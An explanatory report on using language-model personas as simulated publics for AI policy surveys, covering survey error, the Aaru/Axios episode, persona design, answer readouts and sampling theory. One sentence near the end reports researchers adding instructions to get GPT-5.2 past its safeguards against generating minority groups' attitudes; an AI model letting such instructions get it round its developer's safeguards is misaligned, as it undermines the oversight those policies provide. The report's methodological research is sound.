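# Simulated publics in AI policy consultation: which survey-validity checks still work

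## Public consultations, opinion polls and simulated publics

A simulated public is a set of people, invented or modelled on real ones, whose survey answers come from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A researcher describes each person to the model, has it answer as that person, and adds up the answers as a pollster would. Companies now sell the results to brands, campaigns and charities, and news outlets have reported a few of them as findings about what the public thinks. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the method compares with two older ways of hearing from people, the public consultation and the opinion poll.

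In a public consultation, a decision-maker invites people to comment on a proposal before deciding. Anyone may reply, but those who do are the people with the time and motive, and their replies can range from a trade association's forty-page submission to a parent's three-line email. Counting the replies for and against would measure only the views of those who wrote in. Officials instead read them for objections they had not thought of, costs that would fall on the wrong firms, or definitions that would cover hospitals by accident. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI run by the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia. Some governments combine consultation with other methods. Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing, in a commentary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, describe Singapore's Forward SG exercise, which engaged more than 200,000 people through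 partnerships, surveys, roadshows and digital platforms.

In an opinion poll, the pollster chooses who takes part. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages election polls, defines a poll as measuring public opinion by interviewing people selected to represent a population. The most careful pollsters draw a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American institute, sends letters to addresses picked at random from a list of US homes, and nobody can volunteer (*Q&A*, May 2026). Cheaper polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys and whose chances of selection are unknown. Both methods produce an estimate, for example that 60% of adults favour a proposal, but little information about people's reasons.

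A simulated public is a set of personas, which are descriptions of people that a researcher gives a language model to answer as. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) includes a typical one, a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican. Some personas are invented to fit population statistics, while others copy a real person's interview or survey answers. The model generates an answer for each of perhaps several thousand personas, and the researcher reports the totals without conducting any new interviews. Practitioners also call this silicon sampling, and use the terms "synthetic respondents" and "synthetic audiences".

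A simulated public produces a prediction of what a poll would show. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in the forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, argues that a simulation is not a poll because it collects no new data. Some sellers accept this distinction. Ben Warner, who co-founded the British firm Electric Twin, told the newsletter that polls and simulations are different tools for different jobs. The prediction may be correct, and useful if so, but the only way to check it is to ask people, which is the expense the buyer hoped to avoid.

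A simulated public is even less like a consultation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) distinguishes participants, who help shape a policy process, from subjects, whom others observe and model. The people a simulated public represents are only subjects, and cannot object to the question, unless its builders involve them.

### Where error enters a survey

Suppose a government wants to know what share of adults would say yes to the question "Should a company need a government licence before it trains the most capable AI models?" Survey researchers group the possible errors under the term "total survey error", which has two branches, one for who is represented and one for how the answers are measured.

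Errors of representation can start with the list from which the pollster draws the sample. If it contains only home addresses, people who sleep in shelters cannot be selected, which is coverage error. Sampling error arises because another random sample would have given a slightly different share, and it is the only error that the margin of error measures. Nonresponse bias arises when those who answer differ from those who do not on the matter in question. If people who worry about AI are more likely to open the letter, the share for licensing will be too high, and sending twice as many letters will not correct it. Pollsters try to reduce this bias by weighting to census margins, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches known population shares by age, sex, education and similar traits. Weighting helps only to the extent that those traits are related to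 opinions on licensing, and bad weighting can itself cause error. Pew's *Q&A* mentions recent election polls that used proper random samples but weighted them badly and missed by a wide margin.

The measurement branch covers everything between a person's opinion and the recorded answer. One respondent hears "licence" and thinks of a driving test, while another thinks of a fee. A preamble about preventing accidents would probably raise the share that says yes, and so might an earlier question about deepfakes. Many people have never thought about the matter and pick an answer anyway. Others say they don't know, which survey researchers call item nonresponse, and someone has to decide whether to keep them in the total. A respondent who privately finds regulation tiresome may still say yes because it seems the responsible answer, which is social desirability bias. In opt-in panels, some people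 rush through for the reward without reading the questions. According to Pew Research Center, they tend to give positive answers, so on this question they would inflate support for licensing. Finally, whoever codes and tabulates the answers can make mistakes.

Survey researchers have developed checks for most of these errors, based on the ways surveys of people fail. They report the response rate, compare the sample with the census, and try two wordings of a question, each on a random half of the sample.

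### Why simulation tempts its users

Cost is the most obvious reason to simulate a public instead of surveying one. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that high-quality polling has become so much more expensive that pollsters now do less of it relative to cheap opt-in work. Chapron (2026), a researcher in Sweden who wants to know how Europeans would react to new policies on wolves and bears, turned to simulation because a new survey across the continent costs too much. Speed matters as much inside government. Warner, a former Downing Street adviser, recalls in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that when his colleagues lacked survey data on a climate plan, they always said there was no time to get any. He claims his own product is 100,000 times as fast as a traditional survey. Response rates to surveys are also very low. Pew Research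 Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June 2026 poll reports that 86% of the sampled panel members answered, but the rate falls to 3% when Pew counts the people who ignored the original recruitment or have since left. Simulation also appeals for technical subjects such as licensing AI training, because few members of the public have a settled view on them and a language model will produce a fluent answer regardless. The last reason is secrecy, since a survey on a confidential proposal reveals it to thousands of strangers. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, notes that the contents of British budgets tend to leak in advance, and asks why ministers would not want what businesses already use to test ideas in private.

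### The Axios episode

In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported findings from a simulated public as if they came from real people. Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Bentonville, Arkansas, was launching a campaign to halve maternal deaths in the United States and had commissioned research from Aaru, a New York start-up. *Olivia Walton* (2026), an Axios interview with the founder of the nonprofit's maternal health centre, published on 19 March, cited new findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The first version did not mention that Aaru had interviewed nobody. After criticism, Axios added a description of Aaru as an AI simulation research firm and an editor's note, but kept the sentence about what "a majority of people" trust.

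Aaru ran the simulation, and Heartland Forward paid for it and published it. The press release, Heartland Forward's *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), discloses a "simulation-based polling methodology" near the end, but the same sentence describes Aaru as "surveying general-population adults". Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) attributes the results to "Americans" throughout, reporting that 88% view maternal mortality as a serious problem and 78.8% want more federal money for it. It puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%, but an ordinary poll of a thousand people could not have distinguished either figure from an even split.

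In the strangest result, nearly 60% of "respondents" report that they, or someone close to them, had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents are simulated personas, so they have no medical histories or relatives. The figure is a guess at medical histories, whereas the personas' answers on federal funding are at least guesses at opinions. The press release stated that nearly 60% of Americans report such complications.

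In a method note at the end of its document, Heartland Forward claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is free of factors "like bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". Personas do not get tired, but that does not show they are free of bias. A simulation can avoid an error found in human surveys and still be wrong for other reasons, such as what the model learned in training.

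On 31 March, after the correction, a local Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), repeated that 88% of Americans recognise the problem as serious. It credited the nonprofit and mentioned neither Aaru nor simulation. By contrast, 50+1 announced that it would keep simulated respondents out of its averages, including those that pollsters mix with real ones. Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht attacked the use of simulated respondents in a New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*.

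Aaru named its method and stood behind it, which distinguishes the episode from outright fraud. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that Median Strategies, a previously unknown organization, confessed in August 2026 to faking survey results in two prominent election races. A disclosed simulation can be tested, but it is difficult to know which tests are meaningful.

### Who sells and uses simulated publics

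Aaru is the best-known seller, with a valuation of a billion dollars and clients that include McDonald's and the consultancy EY. Its record in public is short. The 2024 presidential election is the main entry: by the account in *AI polls are fake polls*, the company's simulation gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance three days before the vote and, on the eve of it, had her ahead in four swing states that she went on to lose. One of Aaru's founders declared himself content because the results fell within the margin of error. There was no such margin, since nobody had drawn a sample of people. (Silver's own model, which rests on real polls, had Harris at 48.2%, so on the headline odds the two were close.)

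Established research companies are also entering this market. 50+1 notes that Qualtrics began letting clients combine human and synthetic panels in March 2026, a month after a firm called Simile raised $100 million. Key reports that YouGov bought a synthetic-response company in 2024 and that another British pollster, Savanta, rents out personas on demand. She also found that a company called Prime Radiant was developing synthetic respondents to guide canvassers in a British mayoral election. One small American pollster, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 artificial respondents to its 373 real ones.

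Sellers advertise high accuracy. Electric Twin claims 96%, but that figure means little without knowing which questions it covers and what counts as accurate. The company also paid for a comparison with seven human sampling services, which Research Live reported under the headline *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. By contrast, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), from Pew, found that simulations of real panel members estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

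Official use is much harder to confirm. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) asserts that governments are increasingly turning to such tools but names none that has. Key cites a Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters, but she also quotes a co-founder of Prime Radiant, who finds very little appetite for anything synthetic in policy work. Other official experiments only resemble a simulated public. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a 2026 workshop in which participants talked to four AI characters from the year 2040. It was an exercise in imagination and produced no percentages. The British government's Consult tool, which Nesta has helped to assess, uses AI to find themes in real people's written responses to consultations.

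No documented case has been found of a government or an AI company using a simulated public to consult on AI policy. This is weak evidence that none has, since an office that tests a confidential proposal on personas has good reason not to disclose it. The closest example is a benchmark. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes a test in which a model sees how a group of people answered some questions and must predict how the same group answered another, such as whether an emotional bond with a chatbot is acceptable. Because the people are real and have already answered, the model's predictions can be checked against their answers.

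A bad simulation cannot fail most of the usual survey checks. On the day of a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in the north of England, researchers had six leading AI models vote on behalf of 42,265 simulated electors built from census data. University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) reports that four of the six predicted a win for the Reform party. Labour won comfortably. The simulated electorate was far larger than a normal poll sample and matched the census, so a reviewer who checked size and demographic match would have rated the four wrong simulations as highly as the other two. These checks are useful for human surveys because a bad survey can fail them. For every check that pollsters rely on, from random selection to the tests for social desirability, reviewers therefore need to ask whether a bad simulation could fail it.

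## How a simulated public is built

Nearly all builders of simulated publics follow the same five steps. They choose a table that describes the population, turn its rows into personas, put the question to each persona, extract the model's answer, and add up the answers. Each step can be done in several defensible ways, and the choice can change the final percentage by ten points or more.

A population table lists combinations of traits and the number of people who have each combination. Good tables are hard to find because census data mostly cover one trait at a time, such as the number of people over 65 or the number of graduates. A builder who draws each trait separately will create implausible people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. They used US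 census data that combine age, sex, race and state, and drew 1,000 personas for each state. Academic researchers often copy their personas from the respondents to a real survey, which also gives them human answers to compare with. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, used this method to generate 554,940 simulated responses, 60 for each of 9,249 real respondents.

Next, the builder turns each row into text and attaches the question. For the licensing question, the prompt for one persona might read:

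> You are a 52-year-old White woman living in Ohio. You finished high school and work as a clerk in a warehouse. In politics you think of yourself as an independent. Should a company need a government licence before it trains the most capable AI models? Answer Yes, No or Don't know.

The model might return only the word "Yes". If 1,240 of 2,000 personas produce a yes, the builder reports that 62% of adults favour licensing. The population table contains nothing about AI or licences, so any link between being a warehouse clerk in Ohio and holding an opinion on AI licensing has to come from the model.

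### Algorithmic fidelity and the first election tests

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known defence of this procedure and one of the earliest. It argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many different leanings, whereas critics tended to treat the bias of such models as a single lean, for instance towards sexism. The paper also argued that a description of a person could elicit the matching leaning. It called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which a model's links between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds match those in human groups.

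"Out of One, Many" sets four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model reproduces the response patterns of human groups. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. A reader should be able to infer the background in the prompt from an answer, and the answer should follow naturally from that background. The associations among traits, attitudes and behaviour should resemble those in human data.

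If a model meets these criteria, a builder can estimate the share of a population that would say yes:

P(yes) = Σ P(yes | b) × P(b)

Here b stands for a type of person, and the sum runs over all types. The census or a survey supplies P(b), the share of the population in that type. The model supplies P(yes | b), the chance that such a person says yes. As long as the model gets P(yes | b) right, it does not matter that GPT-3 learned from unrepresentative internet text. But if the model's estimate is ten points too high for every type, the total is also ten points too high, however accurate the census.

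To test the idea, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and compared its predictions with the votes those people reported. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the survey. For Donald Trump, it predicted 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 47.7% and 41.2% in the survey. The 2020 prediction was the least accurate, and it is also the most informative because GPT-3's training text predates that election. Predictions for individual voters were mostly good but failed for independents. The personas included party and ideology, which are almost enough on their own to predict how most Americans vote. Few policy questions are that easy to predict, so the failure for independents is a warning.

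In a further test, the researchers gave the model eleven facts from a respondent's interview and had it predict a twelfth. The simulated answers were related to respondents' real traits in broadly the same way as the human answers were. Later researchers have kept the study's basic design but changed the models, the personas and the way of extracting an answer.

### What goes into a persona

Argyle's personas were short lists of survey facts, and demographic lines like these are still the easiest input to produce. A language model can enrich them by adding details such as a job, hobbies and habits. Li and colleagues built about a million personas, ranging from bare census facts to free-form life stories written by a model. The more of a persona the model wrote, the further left its simulated opinions moved. With the most model-written personas, the Democrats won every US state in the simulated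 2024 election. Personas with more generated detail were also more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers* and to value humanities degrees above science and engineering ones. The generated details were more positive in tone than the bare facts, which may partly explain the shift.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) found something similar in nine states. Bare census personas picked the right winner of the 2024 election in eight of them, but personas with added details did so in only five. A simulation can pick the right winner and still get the vote share badly wrong. The bare personas gave the Democrats 98.2% of the vote in California, where Kamala Harris won 58.7%.

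Some builders have access to real people's records and can use those instead. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, October 2026) compared the results builders can get with different amounts of such data. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to simulate demographic groups in five American survey datasets. For each group, it measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the totals to match the human ones.

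On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the mismatch was 16.9% when the prompt contained nothing about the person. Adding one line such as "You are male" reduced it to 15.1%. Personas that the model distilled from people's film reviews scored 16.9%, no better than an empty prompt, and personas from shopping histories scored 16.3%. This was partly because the model had to guess each person's sex, age and party, and wrong guesses put personas in the wrong groups. When the researchers supplied the correct demographics, personas drawn from a different opinion survey improved from 18.4% to 15.9%, still slightly worse than the single line.

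Respondents' own answers to the same survey helped more reliably. Lee and colleagues built personas from 80% of the survey's questions and predicted the answers to the rest. These personas beat the single line in all three repeats, by 0.8 to 2 points. The gain is small, given that the builder must already have interviewed people on most of the questionnaire. Lee and colleagues defend personas because an analyst can trace each simulated answer to a described person, but they warn against using personas built from outside data as a substitute for a real survey.

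*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found that using people's recorded answers improved predictions in several comparisons, but the predicted links between answers were still too strong or too weak. A digital twin is a persona built from the interview or answers of one real, identifiable participant. Park and colleagues made about a thousand digital twins from long interviews.

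The remaining option is to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples, in this case survey questions paired with people's answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on international surveys and brought the simulated distributions of answers closer to the real ones. The method requires human answers to related questions, and few are likely to exist for a proposal as new as licensing AI training.

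### Reading out an answer

The same persona and question can yield quite different data, depending on how the builder extracts the answer. With invented figures, the woman in Ohio might produce any of these:

| Readout | Output for this persona | What enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | Yes | One yes |
| Token probabilities | Yes 0.97, No 0.02, Don't know 0.01 | Those fractions |
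| Distribution stated by the model | Yes 64%, No 21%, Don't know 15% | Those percentages |
| Free text mapped to a scale | "I'd feel better if somebody checked on them first." | One yes, after a second request to classify the sentence |

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes the probability of every possible next token. Argyle and colleagues used these token probabilities, which suited GPT-3 because it simply continued whatever text it received. Most models now go through instruction tuning, extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this distorts the probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that they usually concentrate on a few answers where human opinion is more spread out. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, stated distributions beat token probabilities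 for every instruction-tuned model tested, while models without that tuning did reasonably well with token probabilities. Some commercial models do not reveal the probabilities at all, and *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with one of its models. A builder may therefore be unable to repeat the original method on a current product.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight readouts across ten models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Forcing the model to pick one of the permitted options worked best overall for predicting individuals' answers. On German vote choice, switching to this method from token probabilities raised the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stated distributions were best at matching the share of each answer within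 groups. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not consistently improve the results.

A persona that states a distribution, such as "64% yes", no longer resembles a respondent, because a real woman in Ohio would say yes or no. The builder is in effect asking the model to estimate how people like her would divide. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested both this approach and imitating people one by one on nine tasks, and found that models are often better at estimating the division. That result supports using stated distributions, but using them weakens the claim that anyone has been "interviewed", even in simulation.

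The two approaches can also give very different results. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that one model's estimates of where travellers want to go differed greatly depending on whether it named single destinations or stated percentages. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) treats the choice of readout as a measurement decision, like the choice of answer format in a human survey. A client who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which readout produced it. Accurate totals also do not guarantee realistic respondents, because a simulation can match every total with combinations of answers that no human respondent gave (Kumagae and Kaneko, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, 2026).

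### Where simulations do well

Cummins, a critic of the method, cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the effects the experiments found, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and were on average at least as good as human forecasters'.

A Chilean benchmark has some of the highest accuracy figures for opinion questions. The Centro de Estudios Públicos, a research institute, interviewed a probability sample of 1,482 people face to face in 2024. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, gave language models the traits of those people and compared the simulated answers with the real ones on 16 questions. On trust in political parties, three of the four models matched 94% of respondents. Two models reached 89% on trust in Congress, and the better models reached about 80%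 on trust in the courts, television and the government.

Accuracy was much lower on other subjects. Asked to rate the national economy on a five-point scale, 13 models matched the answers of between 44% and 55% of respondents. Adding political interest and ideology to the personas made some models more accurate and others less. In the later analysis, accuracy was lower still on questions about democracy and the economy's future.

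The three models that scored 94% have identical scores on every measure, and a simulation would get exactly the same scores by giving all 1,482 personas the most common answer. For example, their precision (the share of predictions of each answer that are correct) averages 0.883 when weighted by how common the answers are, which is 0.94 squared, as it would be in such a simulation. The models evidently had the right answer for Chileans as a whole, which could be useful to someone without a survey. But their success on this question is no evidence that they can distinguish one Chilean from another, and one sentence about the country's distrust of parties would have been as informative as the 1,482 personas. González-Bustamante and colleagues, whose funders include a consultancy, conclude that synthetic samples are for now mainly useful for trial runs and complementary analysis.

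### How much depends on the builder

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared an unusually wide range of models in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* The abstract of their unfinished January 2026 draft gives the number of models as 18, but its tables include about thirty. The models answered 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed more than 17,000 Americans. Their median error in the share supporting a policy ranged from 6.5 percentage points for the best model to 22.8 for the worst. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of only 6.7 points but was off by 26.7 points on its worst question. The models relied heavily on each persona's party and used the other traits much less accurately.

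This is a particular problem for small groups, which some advocates consider the best use of simulation because they are expensive to poll. For the 121 Black Republicans in the survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted the majority position correctly on only half the issues, no better than chance. For White Republicans it was correct on 83%. But its median error was about the same for both groups, at 27 and 29 points, so it was also poor at estimating support among White Republicans, who are easy to find.

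Shor and colleagues then tested whether the order of the facts in a persona affects the results, which it ought not to. They shuffled the facts in 200 respondents' personas 100 times, without changing their content or wording. On 13 of the 30 issues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's highest and lowest results differed by at least ten points. On a question about abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, support ranged from 21% to 41%.

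Those are the extremes of 100 runs. The typical variation was smaller, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 4 points, and some of it may come from randomness in the model's answers rather than the order of the facts. With 200 personas, random answers alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points on that abortion question, where the observed standard deviation was 4. On most of the other issues, randomness could explain all of the variation. The cause hardly matters to a client who pays for a single run, because the same personas and question could have produced a figure several points higher or lower.

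Other choices have larger effects. Cummins reran Argyle's test of predicting a twelfth fact from eleven on 500 respondents, using 66 set-ups that varied the model, the prompt style, the amount of background and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. He then measured how closely the pattern of associations in each simulation matched the human pattern. The original study's data gave a correlation of 0.72. Among the 53 set-ups that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one could have judged the method a success or a failure depending on which one they chose. The best combination of model, temperature and background ranked near the bottom third on a different psychological task.

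The wording that introduces the persona also affects the model's answers. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, identified nine common formats, including "You are a Hispanic woman", a mock interview about the persona's background, and a bare name such as "Ms. Garcia". Mock interviews and names produced fewer stereotypes and a closer match to survey answers. One of the smallest of the five models they tested performed best.

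A builder may also get a different answer next year. Bisbee and colleagues, in earlier work that Shor and colleagues discuss, found that results can change significantly when a company updates its model. Both Cummins and Shor and colleagues looked for steady improvement in newer models and did not find it. However, most of the models they used were small or cheap ones from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

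A margin of error covers only sampling error, so it includes none of this variation. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p says yes, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A seller who enters 10,000 personas and a 60% yes share gets a margin of about one percentage point. But all 10,000 personas share the same model, prompt format and readout, so adding more will not average out an error from any of these. A slanted question has the same effect in a human poll, but the pollster's margin still describes a real draw of people. The seller can shrink the simulated margin by generating more personas, up to the limit of the computing budget.

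Cummins recommends that researchers list the defensible set-ups in advance, run them all and publish the full range of results. A client could then see how much the answer depends on the builder's choices, but could not detect an error that all the set-ups share. Such errors exist. In Shor and colleagues' tables, every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

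## Random sampling and nonresponse

A pollster who draws a random sample can estimate support for licensing AI training without any theory of what people think about AI. The method requires only a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* describes this as one of the fundamental principles of survey sampling.

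### Why a random sample works

Suppose a village has four adults and three of them favour licensing, so support is 75%. A pollster who picks two adults at random can draw six possible pairs. The three pairs that include the opponent give a result of 50%, and the other three give 100%. The average over all six is exactly 75%, although no single pair gives that figure, and statisticians therefore call the estimate unbiased. The calculation relies only on every pair being equally likely, so it works for any question and any division of opinion. If some people are less likely to be selected than others, the pollster gives them more weight, so a person with half the usual chance counts twice. Statisticians call this design-based inference because the estimate's credibility comes from how the pollster drew the sample rather than from a model of the people in it.

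Because the pollster knows how the draw works, they can also calculate the margin of error, which measures how much results would vary if other pollsters repeated the draw. For a random sample of 1,000 people in which 60% favour licensing, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 0.030, so the pollster reports 60% plus or minus three points. About 95 of every 100 such samples would produce a range that contains the true share. An even split gives the largest possible margin, 3.1 points, so the pollster can work out the worst case before anyone has answered. The size of the country hardly affects the margin. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred it well.

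### People who do not answer

This reasoning assumes that everyone the pollster selects takes part. Most people do not, as the 3% overall response rate for Pew's June 2026 poll shows. The pollster knows each person's chance of receiving a letter but not the chance that the person will answer it, which survey researchers call the response propensity. Bethlehem gives an approximate formula for the resulting error:

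bias ≈ (covariance of response propensity and opinion) / (mean response propensity)

The covariance is positive if people who favour licensing are more likely to answer than people who oppose it, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two things are unrelated. In this invented example, worry about AI affects both:

| Group | Share of adults | Chance of answering | Support for licensing |
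|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 50% | 6% | 80% |
| Not worried | 50% | 4% | 40% |

True support is 60%, but worried people make up 60% of those who answer, so the survey finds 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%. The formula gives the same four-point bias, because the covariance of 0.002 divided by the mean propensity of 0.05 is 0.04. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so sending more letters does not reduce the bias.

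A low response rate magnifies this bias but does not create it. If the two groups answered at rates of 61% and 59%, the covariance would be the same, but the bias would be only a third of a percentage point. If both answered at 5%, there would be no bias. A low rate is dangerous because it permits very large errors. Bethlehem calculates that in surveys by Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, with response rates of about 60%, the bias on a yes/no question can be at most 41 points. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 volunteers completed in 2006, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 400 points, which excludes no possible error because a percentage cannot be off by more than 100 points.

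To adjust for nonresponse, pollsters estimate each respondent's probability of responding and weight the respondent by its inverse. In the example, a worried respondent would count 1/0.06 and an unworried one 1/0.04, which brings the result back to 60%. To estimate these probabilities, pollsters need some information about the people who did not answer. In one survey, 18,792 of the 32,019 people selected took part, and Statistics Netherlands could model who responds because it could look up everyone selected in government registers.

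Adjusting for nonresponse assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who answer hold the same opinions as those who don't. No register records worry about AI. If worried people are more likely to answer than unworried people of the same age and income, adjusting for those two traits will leave much of the bias in place. The pollster can't detect this from the answers alone, but at least has a list of the people who didn't respond and can telephone some of them.

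### Large samples of volunteers

When people select themselves, there is no random draw to rely on, and it is tempting to rely on size instead. Meng derived an exact formula for the error that results:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes/no question. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. A random draw keeps it close to zero, at around 0.00008 for a population the size of the 2016 American electorate. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes ρ as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control.

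Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. From a large academic survey of the 2016 election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were very slightly less likely to be recorded in the data as his voters. If a dataset with this correlation covered 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, the formula would give an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, whereas the usual margin of error for that many people is 0.06 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate on average as the dataset of 2.3 million.

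Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it also depends on people outside the sample. Meng could calculate it only because an election had supplied the true result. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are correct, so that a person listed as a Trump voter is one.

### Selection in a simulated public

Some builders of simulated publics pick personas at random from census records and know the chance of picking each one. But this selects only descriptions of people, and the model supplies the opinions. The draw therefore gives an unbiased estimate of what the model would produce for all the records, and that figure can differ from public opinion by any amount. The builders also have no sampling frame in the pollster's sense, which is a list of people who could be asked.

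The margin of error that a seller computes from the number of personas therefore reflects only chance variation within the simulation, which can be very small. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer each time they repeated certain nuanced questions. A thousand identical answers would have a margin of error of zero. Some builders use bootstrapping, recalculating a result on many random re-draws from their own data. Verian, a survey company, objects that this tests stability only within the simulation.

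Gallup, the American polling company, is more optimistic about the personas it builds from interviews with members of its own panel. It describes the combined answers of a bank of these personas as approximating the results from a random sample of people, though it is still testing where the method fails. Gallup may be right about many questions, but researchers have to check this against human answers for each subject, whereas a random draw works the same way even for subjects that nobody has studied. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task force report from the American pollsters' association, evaluates AI methods by total survey error and proposes a framework for disclosing how researchers used them.

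A simulated public has no response rate, because nobody received an invitation. The closest equivalent is a refusal by the model. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, had to add instructions to get OpenAI's GPT-5.2 past its safeguards against generating attitudes for minority groups. Such a refusal reflects the developer's policy and is not evidence of whether people in those groups would have answered.

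With simulated respondents, the selection problem lies in the training data. People who publish their views on AI regulation are volunteers, much like those who fill in a web survey, and a model trained on published polls also learns any nonresponse bias they contain. In Meng's terms, the relevant correlation would be between people's opinions and their presence in the training text. Nobody has a list of who is in that text or who is missing, or knows how much each person's writing counted. Researchers therefore cannot telephone the missing people or estimate propensities for inclusion. Digital twins are a partial exception, because their builder knows whom it invited to be interviewed and can adjust for those who declined. That adjustment covers only the interviews, and the model still fills in whatever they leave out.

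### Missing "don't know" answers

This hidden selection may be one reason simulated samples contain too few people without an opinion. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) built personas from the traits of 1,500 Americans and asked both the people and the personas whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Morris did the work for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people.

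| Answer | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

A politician who read only the simulated results would have seen a clear majority for reform, when just over a quarter of the public supported it. Even among people who gave an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the simulated figure.

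The model may have produced no "don't know" answers because people who have never thought about zoning are unlikely to write about it. The prompt could also be the cause, since Morris asked the model for each persona's most likely response. If every demographic group had divided 43–29–28, "don't know" would never have been the most likely response, and even a perfect model would have returned none. Their absence is therefore evidence of an error somewhere in the simulation, but not necessarily in the training data.

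Making a persona ignorant is also difficult. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) tested personas that were told they knew nothing about an item. Each persona rated the real item and an invented twin with a similar name, which no model claimed to recognise. An ignorant respondent should rate the two alike, but across 145,560 ratings, the instructions did not remove the difference. For items with unfavourable facts on record, the ratings shifted by −0.36 when the question concerned a documented hazard and by +0.44 when it was indirect. These shifts nearly cancelled out when pooled, so a check on overall averages could have missed the problem.

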